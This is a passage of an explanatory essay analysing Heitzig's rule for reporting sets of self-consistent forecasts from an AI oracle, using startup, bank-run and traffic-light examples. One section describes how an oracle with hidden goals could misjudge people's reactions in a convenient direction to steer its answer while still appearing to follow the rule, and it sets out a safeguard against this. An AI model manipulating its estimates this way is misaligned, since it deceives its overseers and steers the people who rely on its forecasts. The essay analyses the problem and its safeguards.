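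The condition fails in places because the founder dislikes vagueness. For example, announcing "96% to 100%" gives a slightly lower chance than announcing either 96% or 100% alone. But this does not affect the lower part of the range, and her interval is still 10% to 40%.

### What the set leaves out

Heitzig's 2026 preprint, written with the help of an AI assistant, proves that the sets exist and gives ways to compute them, but its only tests use invented examples. No one seems to have published a reply yet.

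One weakness of Heitzig's rule is that it can give an interval even when there is only one self-consistent answer. The bridge appeal has a single fixed point at 60%, but the rule would give 40% to 60%, because the interval has to include the appeal's 40% chance without a forecast. The rule always gives a single number when the announcement has no effect on the event. A designer could announce a set only for questions with several fixed points, but this would add another decision to the rule.

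The baseline also fits uneasily with Heitzig's objection to asking about a world in which nobody reads the answer, because every set his rule allows includes what happens when the oracle gives no answer. He would reply that readers are free to ignore the answer. That is true, but many readers won't ignore it.

The baseline matters a great deal when it is near an unstable fixed point. If the startup's chance of success without an answer were 79%, the interval would be 10% to 79%, but if it were 81%, the interval would be 81% to 90%. The oracle could easily misjudge the baseline by two percentage points, and that difference would decide whether the founder hears that her company may well fail or that it will probably succeed.

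Heitzig thinks it is right to leave out fixed points that people would not reach from the baseline. He also rejects reporting the range from the baseline to the nearest stable fixed point. With a baseline of 60% and the nearest stable fixed point at 90%, the oracle would report 60% to 90%, but a reader who settled on 60% would bring the chance down to 54%, outside the range. This is a good argument against that rule, but it doesn't show that the founder would rather not know about the 90% outcome, which only the even-handed answer includes.

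That answer has the opposite problem, because she learns very little from "10% to 90%". Some wide answers are unavoidable. No single number would be right for the box that switches abruptly from green to red when the announced probability of green reaches 50%, and the interval has to be 0% to 100%. That interval is correct, but it doesn't help anyone predict which light will come on.

The hardest practical problem may be estimating f. The rule depends on how people would react to many answers that the oracle will never give, but outcomes provide evidence only about the answer it gives. If the founder's unstable fixed point were really at 35% instead of 80%, people starting from 40% would move up to 90%, and the correct interval would be 40% to 90%. An oracle that reported 10% to 40% might never discover its mistake. Heitzig lists this as an open question.

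### Who makes the choice

Once the designers have fixed the rule, the oracle has nothing left to select. The rule also treats success and failure alike, since swapping them would simply turn the answer around. But publishing a set still affects the startup. Under Heitzig's formula, its chance of success depends on the answer as follows:

| What the oracle publishes | Chance of success afterwards |
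|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 10% to 40% | 22% |
| Nothing | 40% |
| 10% to 90% | 41% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% |

Heitzig calls the choice between the smallest set and the even-handed one "a real modelling decision". Here, that choice nearly doubles the startup's chance of success. Whoever writes the rule must also decide whether to allow only intervals and what counts as giving no answer. So with a fixed rule, the people who write it make the choice instead of the oracle.

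This is still an improvement if the main worry is an oracle with hidden goals. People choose a general rule before they know the questions, and others can check whether the oracle followed it. It would be difficult to write a rule about the sizes of sets that favoured one company or candidate across thousands of questions. The oracle could still influence the answer through its estimate of f, because misjudging people's reactions in a convenient direction could change the answer without breaking the rule. Heitzig's safeguard is to grade the network that estimates f only on its accuracy, and to let no learning signal depend on which answer the search selects.

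Staying neutral between outcomes can lead to a worse one, however. Suppose the bank in the newspaper example has a 70% chance of a run if the newspaper publishes nothing. The forecast has stable fixed points at 10% and 90% and an unstable one at 60%, so the smallest interval is 70% to 90%. If depositors act on the middle of that range, the chance of a run rises to 82%. The newspaper could have published 10% instead, which would also have been true and would probably have saved the bank. Bengio and colleagues' harm criterion would select 10% if the designers had named a bank run as the harm.

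Heitzig presents his rule as a possible criterion for the scaffold, not as a competitor to it, though he notes that the scaffold publishes one output and his rule produces a set. He also suggests using sets for estimates of harm, so that a guardrail could release an answer, withhold it or refer it to someone else depending on the highest probability of harm in the set. Designers who combined the two approaches would still have to decide when preventing harm matters more than treating every outcome alike.
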